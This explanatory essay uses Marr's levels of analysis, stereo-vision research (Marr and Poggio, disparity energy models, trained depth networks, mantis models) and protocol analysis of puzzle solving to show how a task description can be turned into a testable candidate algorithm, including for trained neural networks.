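# From task description to algorithm: what Marr's levels and cognitive science teach about forming hypotheses on trained neural networks

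## Marr's three levels and the step from a task to an algorithm

Marr's levels of analysis are three ways of describing any system that processes information, such as a brain, a pocket calculator or a computer program. The computational level describes what the system computes and why that computation suits its purpose. The algorithmic level describes how the system gets from input to output, in terms of the representations it uses and the steps it takes. The implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps. David Marr developed the scheme in the 1970s while studying vision at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Tomaso Poggio reached the same idea independently in Tübingen, and the two then formulated it together.

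It is hard to get from a description of the task to a description of the algorithm, because we can know exactly what a system computes without knowing how. Psychologists and neuroscientists have struggled with this for decades, and many of the procedures they proposed turned out to be wrong. People who study trained neural networks now have the same problem. They can watch a network add two numbers correctly and still not know what procedure it used.

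### A cash register described three times

Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the first chapter of his book *Vision*, introduced the levels with a supermarket cash register. The register adds prices, and Marr explained why it adds rather than multiplies by looking at what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and adding nothing to a basket should not change its price. The total should not depend on the order in which the goods reach the cashier, or on whether the shopper splits them into two piles and pays for each separately. Buying an item and then returning it for a refund should bring the spending back to zero. These are the mathematical rules for zero, commutativity, associativity and inverses, and Marr called it a theorem that together they define addition.

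That is slightly too strong, because the rule "cube both prices, add the cubes, take the cube root" also satisfies all four conditions, and it gives a total of about $1.26 for two items at a dollar each. Adding the expectation that *n* items at a cent each should cost *n* cents leaves addition as the only possible rule for prices in whole cents. The slip does no real harm to Marr's argument, but it shows how easily a list of requirements can be met by candidates its author never thought of.

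Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) complain in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis* that most commentators have left out the "why" half of this level. Their example is a brainstem circuit that receives signals coding the eye's velocity and puts out signals coding where the eye should point. The circuit integrates, meaning that it keeps a running total of velocity over time. It integrates rather than multiplies because, in the physics of the eyeball, the change in position is the running total of velocity. That reason lies in the circuit's environment, and no amount of detail about the neurons would supply it.

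Working out such reasons is called task analysis. Before studying the system that performs a task, the investigator asks what the task requires, what information is available and what constraints the system could rely on. Marr gave an example from colour vision. The light that reaches the eye from a surface depends on both the surface's reflectance and the illumination, but the viewer cares about the surface. Edwin Land and John McCann noticed that illumination usually changes gradually across a scene, while reflectance tends to jump at the edges of surfaces. Filtering out the gradual changes therefore leaves mostly the effect of the surface. Berthold Horn turned this idea into an algorithm that works on all parts of the image in parallel, and Marr suggested how neurons in the retina might run it. By 1982 Marr no longer believed any of it as an account of colour vision or of the retina. He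 kept it as an example of the right style of analysis, which is reasonable, but it also shows that a sensible constraint can lead to a plausible algorithm that the system being studied does not use.

Nothing so far settles how the cash register writes its numbers down. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, XXXVII in Roman and 100101 in binary, and addition is the same operation in all of them. As Bechtel and Shagrir point out, the computational level includes the fact that the inputs and outputs stand for numbers, while the choice of notation belongs to the algorithmic level. Each notation makes some facts easier to see than others. Powers of ten are easy to spot in Arabic numerals, and powers of two in binary. The notation also affects which steps can be used. The usual school method, which adds the rightmost digits first and carries when the sum exceeds nine, makes no sense for Roman numerals.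 Even between decimal and binary, different sums need a carry. Adding 8 and 7 requires one in decimal but not in binary, where 1000 + 0111 gives 1111.

The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. In the cash register, these are wires and transistors. For a child doing the same sum by the same method, they are a brain and perhaps a pencil. Marr also gave the example of a machine that two engineers built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, which ran the standard unbeatable procedure for tic-tac-toe.

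Some observations belong mainly to one level. The spot that lingers after someone looks at a light bulb comes from the physical machinery of the eye. The Necker cube, by contrast, is a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations. A network of neurons with two stable states must be involved in the flipping, but the main part of the explanation is that the drawing can represent two different cubes.

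### The fourth level of 1976

The scheme originally had four levels. Marr and Poggio (1976), in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, listed them as the nature of the computation, the algorithms that implement it, the commitment of an algorithm to particular mechanisms, and the realisation of those mechanisms in hardware. By "mechanisms" they meant, roughly, a set of available components. Marr's working paper of August 1976, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, mentions adders, multipliers and memories. The hardware level concerns how transistors or synapses work.

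Marr's example was the Fourier transform, which takes a signal, such as a second of recorded sound, and returns how much of each frequency it contains. Its mathematical definition doesn't specify how to compute it, and procedures with almost nothing in common can perform the same computation. With fast digital memory, adders and multipliers, one would use the fast Fourier transform, a serial algorithm that James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965. With a laser and photographic plates, one would use an optical method that computes the whole transform in parallel.

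Hardware constrains the choice of algorithm but does not determine it. A digital computer can calculate the Fourier transform with the fast algorithm or by applying the textbook definition directly, frequency by frequency. For 1,024 samples, the direct method takes about a million multiplications and the fast algorithm on the order of ten thousand, but apart from rounding they give the same answer. In Marr's summary, which fits this example, the problem determines the computation, the hardware strongly determines the mechanisms, and the algorithm depends on both the computation and the available mechanisms.

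The 1982 version no longer has a separate level for mechanisms, and it puts representation with the algorithm at the middle level. Most later writers use this three-level form, though they disagree about how far the levels can be studied separately.

### One sum, three procedures

A system could compute 49 + 2 in several ways. Column addition adds the units, 9 and 2, to get 11, writes 1 and carries 1, then adds the carried 1 to the 4 to get 5, giving 51. Counting up starts at the larger number, 49, and goes up by ones to 50 and then 51. Table lookup finds the stored entry for the pair (49, 2), which is 51. Each is a candidate algorithm, a step-by-step procedure that has been proposed, but not yet established, as the one a system uses. The description "it adds" fits all three.

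These methods produce different errors. A column adder who forgets the carry answers 41, which is ten too low. Someone counting up who loses track by one says 50 or 52. A bad entry in a table could hold any number, and would give the same wrong answer every time while the neighbouring sum 48 + 2 stayed correct. One wrong answer is seldom enough to identify the method, since 52 could be a miscount or a misread table, but a few hundred wrong answers have a recognisable pattern.

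Delays separate the candidates too, if the sums are well chosen. Suppose that column addition gets its single-digit sums from memory, at the same speed for each, and that a carry takes extra time. Four sums are then enough:

| Sum | Steps if counting up | Carries if adding columns | Entries read if looking up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 + 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 41 + 8 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| 49 + 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
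| 49 + 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

A system that counts is slow on the sums with 8, and one that adds columns is slow on the sums with 49. A system that looks up every answer should take about the same time on all four sums.

Column addition assumes some way of adding single digits. It could get 11 from 9 and 2 by counting or by looking up the sum in a small table, so one candidate algorithm can include another. A person who carries digits and counts within each column would be slowed by both the carrying and the counting. Real proposals tend to be mixtures like this, which makes them harder to tell apart than the textbook versions.

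The list does not stop at three. Buller notes in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* that if one algorithm computes a function, indefinitely many do, since anyone can add steps that don't change the result. He discusses the philosopher Owen Flanagan's example of a computer that returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126 for the inputs 1 to 6. One program that does this computes (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n, and another ends with + (2n − n) instead of + n. Flanagan was inclined to accept both as explanations of the computer's behaviour. Buller objects that they imply incompatible sequences of states, so at most one of them is true of the machine. The difference doesn't matter for predicting the answers, but it does matter to someone who wants to know what the machine will do if a part breaks, or who wants to change one part of its behaviour and leave the rest alone.

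Buller thinks we shouldn't simply prefer the shortest program, because nothing guarantees that a brain uses efficient procedures. Simplicity is still a reasonable way to decide which candidate to test first.

### Four kinds of match

The remaining step is to compare the candidate algorithm with the system on their outputs, errors and timing, intermediate quantities, and the effects of intervention.

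Agreement in outputs is the most obvious requirement and the weakest. All three ways of adding meet it on 49 + 2. It can mislead about what the system computes as well as how. Someone who tried Flanagan's computer only on the numbers 1 to 5 would conclude that it copies its input, because copying fits every result they saw. *Mind Body World* (Dawson, 2013) uses the standard term weak equivalence for this kind of agreement and calls it necessary but not sufficient for a good model of human thought.

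Errors and response times carry more information because they are by-products of how people do a task, not something people aim to produce. Marr wrote that "different algorithms tend to fail in radically different ways" when they are pushed to their limits or deprived of information they need. Simple addition was an early test case. Groen (1967), in *An Investigation of Some Counting Algorithms for Simple Addition Problems*, wrote out several models of how a child might add, each precise enough to test, and gave first-graders sums to evaluate them. *Some Counting Models for First Grade Performance Data on Simple Addition Facts* reports that the children made too few errors for any systematic analysis, which left response times as the evidence. If people count up, the time should grow with the size of the numbers. According to Lund, in *Combining Models Single Digit Arithmetic Magnitude Comparison*,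 this holds for children, while adults' performance looks more like memory lookup. So children and adults probably use different procedures for the same task, even though both do it correctly.

Dawson's example of an informative error involves an animal that learns which corner of a rectangular arena holds food. The experimenter takes the animal out, disorients it and puts it back. If the walls are alike except in length, the diagonally opposite corner has the same arrangement of long and short walls, so an animal that steers by the shape of the room should confuse those two corners and avoid the other two. An animal following a smell near the food that the experimenter overlooked should not make that mistake.

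The weakness of this kind of evidence is mimicry, where two different algorithms predict the same observations. Counting predicts that response time rises with the size of the numbers. A lookup table would produce a similar rise if people retrieved larger sums more slowly, for example because they had practised them less. Interpreting timing data always requires an assumption about how long each step takes, and changing that assumption can make a wrong algorithm fit the data.

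Intermediate quantities are the things a procedure works out on the way to its answer. Column addition produces a carry, and counting up produces a running count. If a child writes a small 1 above the tens column, the carry is visible on the paper, but Dawson describes evidence of this kind as notoriously hard to collect from people, because nobody can observe their internal processing directly. Buller gives an exact version of the requirement. Two procedures are strongly equivalent if they have the same inputs and outputs and every intermediate state *S* of one has exactly one counterpart *f*(*S*) in the other, such that whenever the first goes from *S*₁ to *S*₂, the second goes from *f*(*S*₁) to *f*(*S*₂). Dawson uses the term more strictly, also requiring the two systems to have the same underlying architecture. By his standard, a child and a cash register that both carry digits would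 still not be strongly equivalent. Buller's version is more useful for asking which algorithm a system uses.

Finding the right quantity inside a system does not show that the system uses it. Suppose an engineer opens the register and finds a wire whose voltage is high during 49 + 2 and low during 41 + 2. The wire might hold the carry, or it might only drive an indicator lamp while a lookup table produces the answer. To find out, the engineer has to intervene by running 41 + 2 with the wire forced high. The register should print 53 if the wire holds the carry, and 43 if it only drives the lamp. Copying the wire's state from the run on 49 + 2 into the run on 41 + 2 is the same test, and researchers who do this to a neural network call it an interchange intervention. This is the most demanding of the four kinds of match, because the candidate has to predict a particular wrong answer. Psychologists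 can seldom do anything like it to a person.

### What a trained network is

A neural network takes in numbers, which may encode the pixels of an image or a text cut into short pieces called tokens, and passes them through layers of simple units. A typical unit multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the products, and applies a fixed function to the total, such as replacing negative totals with zero. The weights usually start out random. A training program runs the network on many examples and scores the results by a training objective, the quantity that training is meant to improve. For a language model, this is typically how accurately it predicts the next token. After each batch of examples, the program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. With enough of these adjustments, the network may do the task well.

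No one chooses a procedure during this process. The programmers write the layers and the training program, neither of which contains instructions for carrying digits. The usual objective scores only the output, so a network that carries digits and one that has memorised a table get the same score wherever their answers agree. In Marr's 1976 terms, the programmers supply the mechanisms (weighted sums and a few fixed functions), and training determines how they are used.

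Unlike a brain, a trained network can be inspected completely. Anyone who has the weights can print them all, record the output of every unit and repeat the calculation as often as they like. That gives a complete description at the implementation level, which for a large language model runs to billions of numbers. Someone could use it to calculate the model's answer to 49 + 2 by hand, one multiplication at a time, and still not know whether the model's algorithm carries a one.

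## Deriving an algorithm from physical constraints: stereo vision

Stereo vision, or stereopsis, is the ability to see depth by comparing the images in the two eyes. Marr and Poggio (1976), in *Cooperative Computation of Stereo Disparity*, derived an algorithm for it from two facts about physical surfaces. In 1979 they proposed a very different algorithm, and neurophysiologists have since studied cells in the visual cortex that do not fit either one well.

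The two eyes view a scene from slightly different positions, so an object's image usually falls in a slightly different place in each eye. This difference, called disparity, depends on the object's distance. Disparity is easy to measure once the visual system has found the same spot on a surface in both images. Finding these matching spots is harder, and is known as the correspondence problem.

Béla Julesz showed in 1960 that people can solve this problem without recognising anything in either image. He used random-dot stereograms, which can be made by copying a field of random dots, shifting a central square of the copy slightly to one side, and filling the gap with fresh dots. Each image alone looks like noise, but when each eye sees one of them, the square appears in front of the background or behind it. People therefore can't be finding the square in each image first and then comparing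 its positions.

Suppose each eye sees four identical dots. Any dot in the left image could be paired with any dot in the right, which makes 16 possible matches. Only four are correct, and the other 12 are false targets. You can't tell whether a match is correct by looking at that pair of dots alone.

### From two facts to a network

Marr and Poggio looked for extra information in the physical world. A point on a surface is in only one place at a time, so their uniqueness rule allows each item in an image at most one disparity. Matter also holds together in separate objects, and the bumps and hollows on an object's surface are usually small compared with its distance from the viewer, so their continuity rule requires disparity to vary smoothly almost everywhere. The exceptions are the edges of objects, where depth jumps, but edges take up only a small part of an image.

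The facts are about points on surfaces, but an eye receives only light, and a point in the image doesn't always correspond to a single point on a surface. When a goldfish swims in a bowl, many points in the image receive light from both the fish and the glass. Such a point has no single depth, so uniqueness doesn't apply to it. A sharp change in brightness usually comes from a single source, either the fish, the bowl or a reflection, so it has one position in space. Marr and Poggio therefore meant the rules to apply to edges and similar features. In a random-dot stereogram, they could use the positions of the dots.

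They then built the rules into the wiring of a network. It has one cell for every possible match, at position (*x*, *y*) and disparity *d*, and an active cell means that the network currently accepts that match. Two active cells on the same line of sight from one eye would give one dot two disparities, so cells on the same line inhibit each other. Neighbouring cells with the same disparity fit a smooth surface, so they excite each other. At the start, every cell with a dot in both eyes is on, whether the match is true or false. All the cells then update together, round after round, by the rule

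*C*ₙ₊₁ = σ(*E*ₙ − ε*I*ₙ + *C*₀)

Here *C*ₙ is the state of one cell after *n* rounds, 1 for on and 0 for off. *E*ₙ is the number of active cells in a small disc around it in the same disparity layer, and *I*ₙ is the number of other active cells on the two lines of sight through it. The constant ε sets the strength of inhibition. *C*₀ is the cell's starting state, which gives a small permanent advantage to matches found in the original images. The function σ returns 1 if the total reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise.

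In their simulations, Marr and Poggio set ε to 2, the threshold to 3 and the diameter of the disc to five cells. The counts in this example are invented. A cell that represents a true match, with 11 active neighbours in its disc and four active rivals on its lines of sight, has a total of 11 − 2 × 4 + 1 = 4, so it stays on. A false match with four rivals but only five active neighbours gets 5 − 8 + 1 = −2 and switches off. A true match in a crowded spot, with 11 neighbours and seven rivals, also gets −2 and switches off. If a later round leaves it with nine active neighbours and one rival, its total is 9 − 2 + 1 = 8 and it comes back on. The algorithm therefore needs many rounds. Marr and Poggio called it cooperative because each cell's update depends only on the cells around it, but together the cells produce a consistent surface across the whole image.

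The simulated network had seven disparity layers, from −3 to +3 dots. It was tested on a stereogram with half its positions filled, whose hidden surface was stepped like an upside-down wedding cake. The network started in disorder and had found the surface by round 14. It also worked with fewer than 10% of the positions filled, but took longer, and at 5% it needed a threshold that adjusted to the overall activity. It could preserve the difference between a circle and an octagon. In sparse stereograms, however, people see cleaner outlines than the network found.

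So uniqueness and continuity are enough to solve random-dot stereograms, at least with these settings. This is only agreement in outputs, the weakest of the four kinds of match. Marr and Poggio didn't claim that the brain works this way, and Marr wrote in August 1976 that it might instead use a simpler algorithm that scans the scene in sequence. Which algorithm was more plausible depended largely on whether the brain has many narrowly tuned disparity layers, as the network requires, or just three broad pools of cells, for objects nearer than the point the eyes are fixed on, at about its depth, and beyond it. With three pools covering a narrow range, false targets almost disappear, but the eyes have to keep adjusting to bring each surface into range.

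### A second algorithm from the same rules

In *A computational theory of human stereo vision*, Marr and Poggio (1979) gave up the cooperative network as their account of how people match the two images. Nobody had shown that it or any similar algorithm worked on natural images. It also fitted human stereo vision badly in several ways.

Eye movements seem to matter for human stereo vision, but the 1976 network can in principle solve a stereogram without them. Some people can fuse a stereogram even when one image is 15% larger than the other. This size difference puts the dots progressively further out of line, by 15 dots over a width of 100, but a cell in the network gets support only from neighbours with exactly its own disparity. People can also fuse a sharp image with a badly blurred one. Such results suggested that the visual system compares the two eyes' images separately at several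 scales, from coarse to fine, through independent spatial-frequency channels.

The last problem was that people with their eyes held still can fuse only a small range of disparities, called Panum's fusional area. Estimates ran from 6 to 18 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree). A range this small contains few false targets, so there is little need for a cooperative network to eliminate them.

The new algorithm had five steps:

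1. Filter each image with bar-shaped masks of four sizes, at about twelve orientations.
2. In each filtered image, mark the zero-crossings, where the filter's output changes sign. These correspond roughly to edges. Mark the ends of lines as well.
3. For each mask size and orientation, match features of the same sign in the two images, searching only over disparities up to about the width of the mask's central region.
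4. Use the matches from the wide masks to turn the eyes inwards or outwards, until the narrow masks come within their own search range.
5. Store the matches in a memory buffer, the "2½-D sketch", which holds the rough depth and orientation of the visible surfaces.

The third step avoids most false targets because zero-crossings of the same sign seldom lie close together in a filtered image. Marr and Poggio calculated the odds for a mask whose central region has width *w*. A search that covers a distance of *w*/2 in each direction has less than a 5% chance of including a false candidate. When the search extends to *w* in each direction, about half the matches are ambiguous. Most of those have two candidates, one nearer than the point of fixation and one further away, and the algorithm picks whichever agrees with its unambiguous neighbours.

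Wider masks therefore cover a larger range of disparities, but less precisely. At the centre of gaze, the authors estimated that the widest masks cover disparities up to 12 arcminutes either way, with a resolution of 40 arcseconds, and the narrowest up to 3 arcminutes, with a resolution of 10 arcseconds. Eye movements let the system have both range and precision, though not everywhere at once.

Marr and Poggio still had to explain why fusion shows hysteresis, meaning that it depends on what came before. Derek Fender and Julesz had reported in 1967 that people need the two images to be fairly well aligned before they can fuse them, but that an experimenter can then pull the fused images apart by about 2 degrees before the depth disappears. A cooperative network could explain this, since its active cells support one another and a settled pattern resists change. The matching steps of the new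 algorithm have no hysteresis, so Marr and Poggio proposed that the depth persists because it is already stored in the buffer, an idea that Fender and Julesz had suggested earlier.

Hysteresis had looked like evidence for cooperation between cells, but a simple matcher with a memory also predicts it, which makes this a case of mimicry. Marr and Poggio had independent reasons for proposing a memory, so it was not just an ad hoc way to save the theory. The visual system needs somewhere to combine depth from stereo with information from motion, shading and texture, and to keep its results while the eyes move. They also graded their predictions with up to three stars, where three meant that a failure would disprove the theory. One three-star prediction was that, with the eyes still, the largest disparity people can fuse at the centre of gaze is about 12 arcminutes, or possibly 20. If the true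 range were much larger than the masks allow, false targets would again be a serious problem, and a cooperative process within each channel might be needed.

Both algorithms rely on uniqueness and continuity. In the second, continuity justifies using coarse matches to guide the search for fine ones, and uniqueness justifies accepting a lone candidate without further checks. The same task analysis had produced two procedures with very little in common. Marr and Poggio chose between them mostly on evidence about human vision, including the range of disparities people can fuse and the kinds of image degradation that still allow fusion. Another point in the second algorithm's favour was that Eric Grimson and Marr had programmed it and found it apparently reliable on natural images.

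### Neurons that prefer impossible images

Meanwhile, neurophysiologists were recording from the primary visual cortex, or V1, where the brain begins to compute disparity. The standard model of the disparity-tuned cells there is the disparity energy model, which Izumi Ohzawa, Gregory DeAngelis and Ralph Freeman published in 1990. In this model, each simple cell has a receptive field in each eye, a pattern of regions where light excites or inhibits the cell. The cell weights each eye's image by that eye's pattern, adds the two results, sets a negative total to zero and squares a positive one. A complex cell then adds the outputs of four simple cells that prefer the same disparity but have staggered patterns.

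The squaring makes the cell sensitive to matches. *Stereopsis without correspondence* (Read, 2023) shows this with a toy example. Suppose an image patch can drive each eye's receptive field by 1, 2 or 3 units. Matching patches then give sums of 2, 4 and 6, and mismatched patches give 3, 4 and 5. Both average 4, so a cell that only adds responds equally to matches and mismatches on average. After squaring, the average response is higher for matches (about 18.7) than for mismatches (about 16.7), but a mismatched 2 and 3 still excites the cell far more than a matched 1 and 1.

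Read calls this weak correspondence. Computer stereo programs mostly compare patches with a measure that gives every perfect match the top score, and as of 2023 nobody had found a neuron that does so. A strong response from a V1 cell could mean that the disparity is right or that the image has high contrast. In the 1976 network, by contrast, an active cell stands for an accepted match.

Experimenters have also tested V1 cells with contrast-reversed stereograms, in which every dark dot in one eye corresponds to a bright dot in the other. No ordinary surface produces such images, and an algorithm that pairs features of the same sign has no correct match to find. The cells still respond, but their preferences reverse, so the disparity that normally excites a cell most now suppresses it. The energy model predicts this reversal because flipping the contrast in one eye turns the cell's sum into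 a difference. However, the reversal in real cells is weaker than the model predicts.

These responses don't refute the idea that the brain matches features. According to Read, the response to contrast-reversed dots almost disappears in inferotemporal cortex, which is much further along the visual pathway. V1 may make rough comparisons that later areas use to work out the matches.

Many V1 cells are more puzzling because their receptive fields have different patterns in the two eyes. *Stereo Vision, Models of* explains how this differs from a shift in position. Moving one eye's receptive field sideways changes the cell's preferred disparity but not the shape of its tuning curve. Changing the phase, which means sliding the light and dark bands within the receptive field, does change the curve's shape. A phase difference of half a cycle turns the central peak into a trough. A phase-disparity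 cell responds best to one pattern in the left eye and a different one in the right, which a single physical feature would never produce.

If V1 exists to find matches, these cells are hard to explain. Read and Cumming (2017), in *Visual Perception*, recall suggesting earlier that such cells help the brain recognise false matches. That explanation still treats the task as solving the correspondence problem, and gives the cells a role in solving it. A different explanation came from a trained neural network.

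### A network trained to tell near from far

Goncalves and Welchman (2017), in *“What Not” Detectors Help the Brain See in Depth*, built a small network with roughly the structure of the energy model and set its details by training. They used 100 photographs with known depth at each point to generate left-eye and right-eye views, which they cut into patches of 30 by 30 pixels. The network had 28 types of simple unit, each with a receptive field for each eye, applied across the whole patch. Two output units used the simple units' activity to classify the patch as near or far. At the start of training, each unit's receptive fields were identical in the two eyes, so no unit had a disparity preference.

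After training, the network was right on 99.23% of new natural patches. It was also right on 99.93% of random-dot stereograms, although it hadn't been trained on any. On contrast-reversed stereograms it was right only 8.83% of the time, far below the 50% expected by chance, so it was reliably getting the depth backwards. Its outputs showed the same weakened reversal as V1 cells, although nobody had designed it to do this. Most of the simple units had also developed receptive fields that differed between the eyes in both position and phase.

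The activity of the network's units showed where the reversal came from. Contrast-reversed dots greatly increased the activity of the units that suppress the correct output but left the units that excite it about as active as before, so suppression outweighed excitation. The paper concludes that mismatched features are useful as evidence against a depth, and calls these responses "what not" detection.

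They then reduced the network's method to a formula:

log *L*(δ) = Σ *rᵢwᵢ*(δ)

*L*(δ) is the likelihood that the disparity is δ, *rᵢ* is the activity of simple unit *i*, and the sum runs over all the units. The weight *wᵢ*(δ) measures how well the unit's left and right receptive fields match when one is shifted by δ. For example, a unit with an activity of 5, a weight of 0.8 for the near disparity and a weight of −0.6 for the far disparity adds 4 to the score for near and subtracts 3 from the score for far. Every unit contributes to the score for every disparity, whereas in the energy model a complex cell takes input only from simple cells that prefer the same disparity as it does. The trained weights followed this rule closely, with a correlation of 0.89.

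An intervention supported this account by showing that the network hardly depended on the units that look most like match detectors. When Goncalves and Welchman removed these units, the seven types whose receptive fields had nearly the same phase in both eyes, accuracy stayed at 99.97%. Removing seven types at random usually reduced accuracy considerably, and had only a 3.8% chance of leaving it that high.

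Like people, the network judged depth better when a stereogram mixed dark and bright dots than when all its dots were the same brightness, a result the energy model has trouble reproducing. In a mixed stereogram, a wrong disparity often lines up a dark dot with a bright one, which is evidence against that disparity. The network also got the order of depth right at the edges of objects where one eye sees a strip of background that the other can't. Under the uniqueness rule, such a strip has no match and gets no disparity.

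As the paper says, the network extracts depth without explicitly solving the correspondence problem. But its task was to sort small patches into near and far, which didn't require working out which dot in one eye's image matches which dot in the other's. It could do this well and still be useless for building a detailed depth map. A search for the images that most excite the output units found a single edge, shifted sideways between the eyes, so the output units are tuned to real matches even though few of the simple units are.

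Read and Cumming were impressed that the weakened reversal came out of training on natural images, since earlier models that showed it were built by hand to do so. They were more cautious about treating the network as a description of V1. Each output unit draws on more than 4,000 simple units, which is a lot for a V1 complex cell. Of the 28 types of simple unit, 19 (68%) were tuned-inhibitory, meaning that one particular disparity silences them, compared with only about 16% of real neurons.

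Training favours such units for a good reason. The response of a cell that prefers a certain disparity also varies with contrast, so it is ambiguous. An ideal tuned-inhibitory cell has opposite patterns in its two receptive fields, and its inputs cancel at its null disparity whatever the contrast, so its silence is strong evidence about disparity. Read and Cumming suggest that the brain relies less on these cells because V1 has to encode contrast, orientation and much else, while the network was trained on disparity alone. If they are right, the network got the wrong proportion of these cells because its training objective covered only part of what V1 does.

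### Useful depth without matching

Read (2023) questions the task description more directly. Evolution requires useful behaviour from stereo vision, not necessarily the image matching and depth map that researchers had generally assumed. A praying mantis needs to know which prey is closer and whether it is close enough to catch, and Read showed that very simple models can provide both without computing disparity as a separate quantity.

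One model controls where the mantis turns its head. Its input units represent positions in each eye, its output units represent directions, and each output unit adds up its weighted inputs. The head turns in the direction of the most active output unit. Read trained the model on 100,000 scenes, each containing four spheres that looked equally large, with the nearest as the correct target. After training, the weights favoured the pair of positions that a nearby object occupies in the two eyes. A near object therefore excites the output unit for its direction through both eyes, while a distant object in the same direction excites that unit less and partly inhibits it. When two targets looked equally large but differed in distance by more than about 20%, the model almost always chose the nearer. No unit responds more to matching images than to mismatched ones, even on average.

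The other model, which controls when the mantis strikes, has a single binocular neuron. Its receptive field in each eye has an excitatory centre and an inhibitory surround, and the two centres line up on an object straight ahead at catching distance. A threshold keeps the neuron from responding when only one eye sees the target. Like real mantises, the model strikes most often at targets about 10 degrees across and about 2.5 centimetres away.

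Mantises even appear to reject false matches. Two large, distant objects can be placed so that the left eye's image of one and the right eye's image of the other together look just like a single small object within reach. Mantises strike at this "ghost" about half as often as at a real target. In the model, which has only one neuron, the chance of a strike falls from 70% for a real target to 20% for the ghost. Each distant object excites the neuron through one eye but falls in the inhibitory surround of the other eye's receptive field. A real target within reach causes no such inhibition, so the neuron can respond less to the ghost without comparing rival matches. A researcher who assumed that mantises solve the correspondence problem would naturally take their behavior as evidence of a sophisticated matching process.

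Other behaviour also shows that mantises use the simpler method. If an experimenter shifts the target up in one eye and down in the other, mantises keep striking until the vertical difference reaches about 15 degrees. That limit is the same for large and small targets, so it doesn't depend on how much the two images overlap. In the model, the size of the excitatory centre sets the limit.

Neither model fully explains mantis stereo vision. Mantises adjust the reach of their strike to the target's distance, which a single neuron can't explain, and their brains contain several classes of disparity-sensitive cell. But the models do show that "find the matching points and compute a depth map" describes one way of getting depth, not the task itself. By treating it as the goal, researchers had ruled out simpler algorithms before testing any.

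The description may still be right for people. Read accepts that the goal of human stereo vision is a detailed map of disparity, which requires solving the correspondence problem. In a repeating pattern of stripes, for instance, V1 cells respond to several equally good local matches, but people see the one depth that agrees with the pattern's edges. *When is a disparity not a disparity?* (2023) suggests that the whole problem may be a product of artificial dot patterns, because real surfaces have gradients of texture that leave no ambiguity. This seems too strong. Read points out that complex natural scenes often contain many small patches that look almost identical, and people can see depth in the artificial patterns. Even for those patterns, though, an algorithm doesn't have to discard the false matches. Ng and Farell (2019), in *Solving the stereo correspondence problem with false matches*,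 observe that the false matches form a symmetrical pattern with the true ones along its axis, and propose using that pattern to find the surface.

Humans and monkeys can see shapes in random-dot stereograms whose dots change from moment to moment, even though neither eye's image alone contains any information about the shape. There is no evidence that mantises can do this.

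## Inferring processing steps from spoken reports, response times and errors

Marr and Poggio took their rules for stereo vision from facts about physical surfaces. Psychologists who studied how people solve puzzles or search their memory had no such facts to use, so they worked backwards from behaviour. They recorded what people said while working, how long they took and what mistakes they made, then looked for a procedure that would produce the same behaviour.

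### A puzzle solved out loud

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, at Carnegie-Mellon University, asked people to think aloud while solving puzzles. In one puzzle, the solver must replace each letter with a different digit so that DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT is a correct sum. The only hint is that D is 5.

Simon and Newell, in *Human Problem Solving*, counted 9! = 362,880 ways of assigning the other nine digits to the other nine letters. Trying them all at five a minute would take about 50 days without a break, but many people finish within ten minutes because some columns have very few unknowns. In the rightmost column, 5 + 5 gives T = 0 and a carry of 1. In the fifth column from the right, O + E gives O, so E must be 0 or 9, and since T is 0, E is 9. Working on the most constrained column each time solves nearly the whole puzzle without guessing. It also determines the order in which the letters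 are solved, roughly T, E, R, A, L, G, N, B and O, and people solve them in about that order.

This order is weaker evidence of a person's procedure than it looks, because it comes mostly from the puzzle. Simon and Newell point out that the better a person adapts to a task, the more their behaviour depends on the task and the less it reveals about them. Simon and Newell therefore needed the intermediate steps to find the procedure.

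In *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence*, Waterman and Newell (1971) describe how to infer processing steps from a recording of one person solving a problem. The experimenter told him to say whatever was on his mind and warned him that he would hear "please talk" whenever he fell silent. A typist transcribed the tape, and the analyst divided the transcript into short phrases, each about one topic.

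The analyst then defined a problem space, which consists of the kinds of things the solver can know about the puzzle and the operations that produce new knowledge. This solver could know, for instance, that a letter equals a certain digit, is odd, or is greater than some number. His operations were working through a column, assigning a value to a letter, listing a letter's possible values, and testing whether a digit was allowed. The phrase "therefore, T is zero" counts as the result of working through column 1.

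The last step was to write a production system, an ordered list of rules that each pair a condition with an action. At every moment the system carries out the first rule whose condition holds. Four of the rules for this solver were roughly these:

- If you know a letter's value, find a column that contains the letter and work through it.
- If your goal is to find a particular letter, find a column that contains it and work through that column for the letter.
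- If your goal is to find all the letters, choose one and make it your goal.
- If you have worked out a digit for a letter, test whether the digit is allowed.

Starting from D = 5, the candidate system processes column 1 and gets T = 0 with a carry of 1. It tests the zero, looks for another T and finds none. It then chooses R, finds it in column 2, and infers that R is odd, because L + L is even and the carry adds 1. In the transcript, the solver reaches the same results in the same order, and even asks himself whether there are any other T's. The system therefore matches the solver's intermediate results, which a correct final answer alone would not show.

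However, the solver went back over column 2 just after this point, and these rules can't reproduce that without additions. An analyst who adds a rule whenever the system departs from the transcript will always end up with a good fit. A fairer test would be to use the finished rules to predict what the same person says about a new puzzle. Waterman and Newell listed prediction among the things to automate, but in 1971 they were still far from automating it. They also called protocol analysis "an informal art", and wanted a program to do the coding partly because it would apply the same rules every time.

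Behaviour is more informative where the task doesn't force it. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess players follow one line of moves until they reach a position they can judge, then return to the current position and start on another line. Simon and Newell describe a chess program that seems to search more efficiently by keeping a list of promising positions and switching between them. People would have to remember many positions to do the same. Every player de Groot studied used the less efficient method even though nothing in chess requires it, which is good evidence that limited memory shapes the procedure.

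### What people can and can't report

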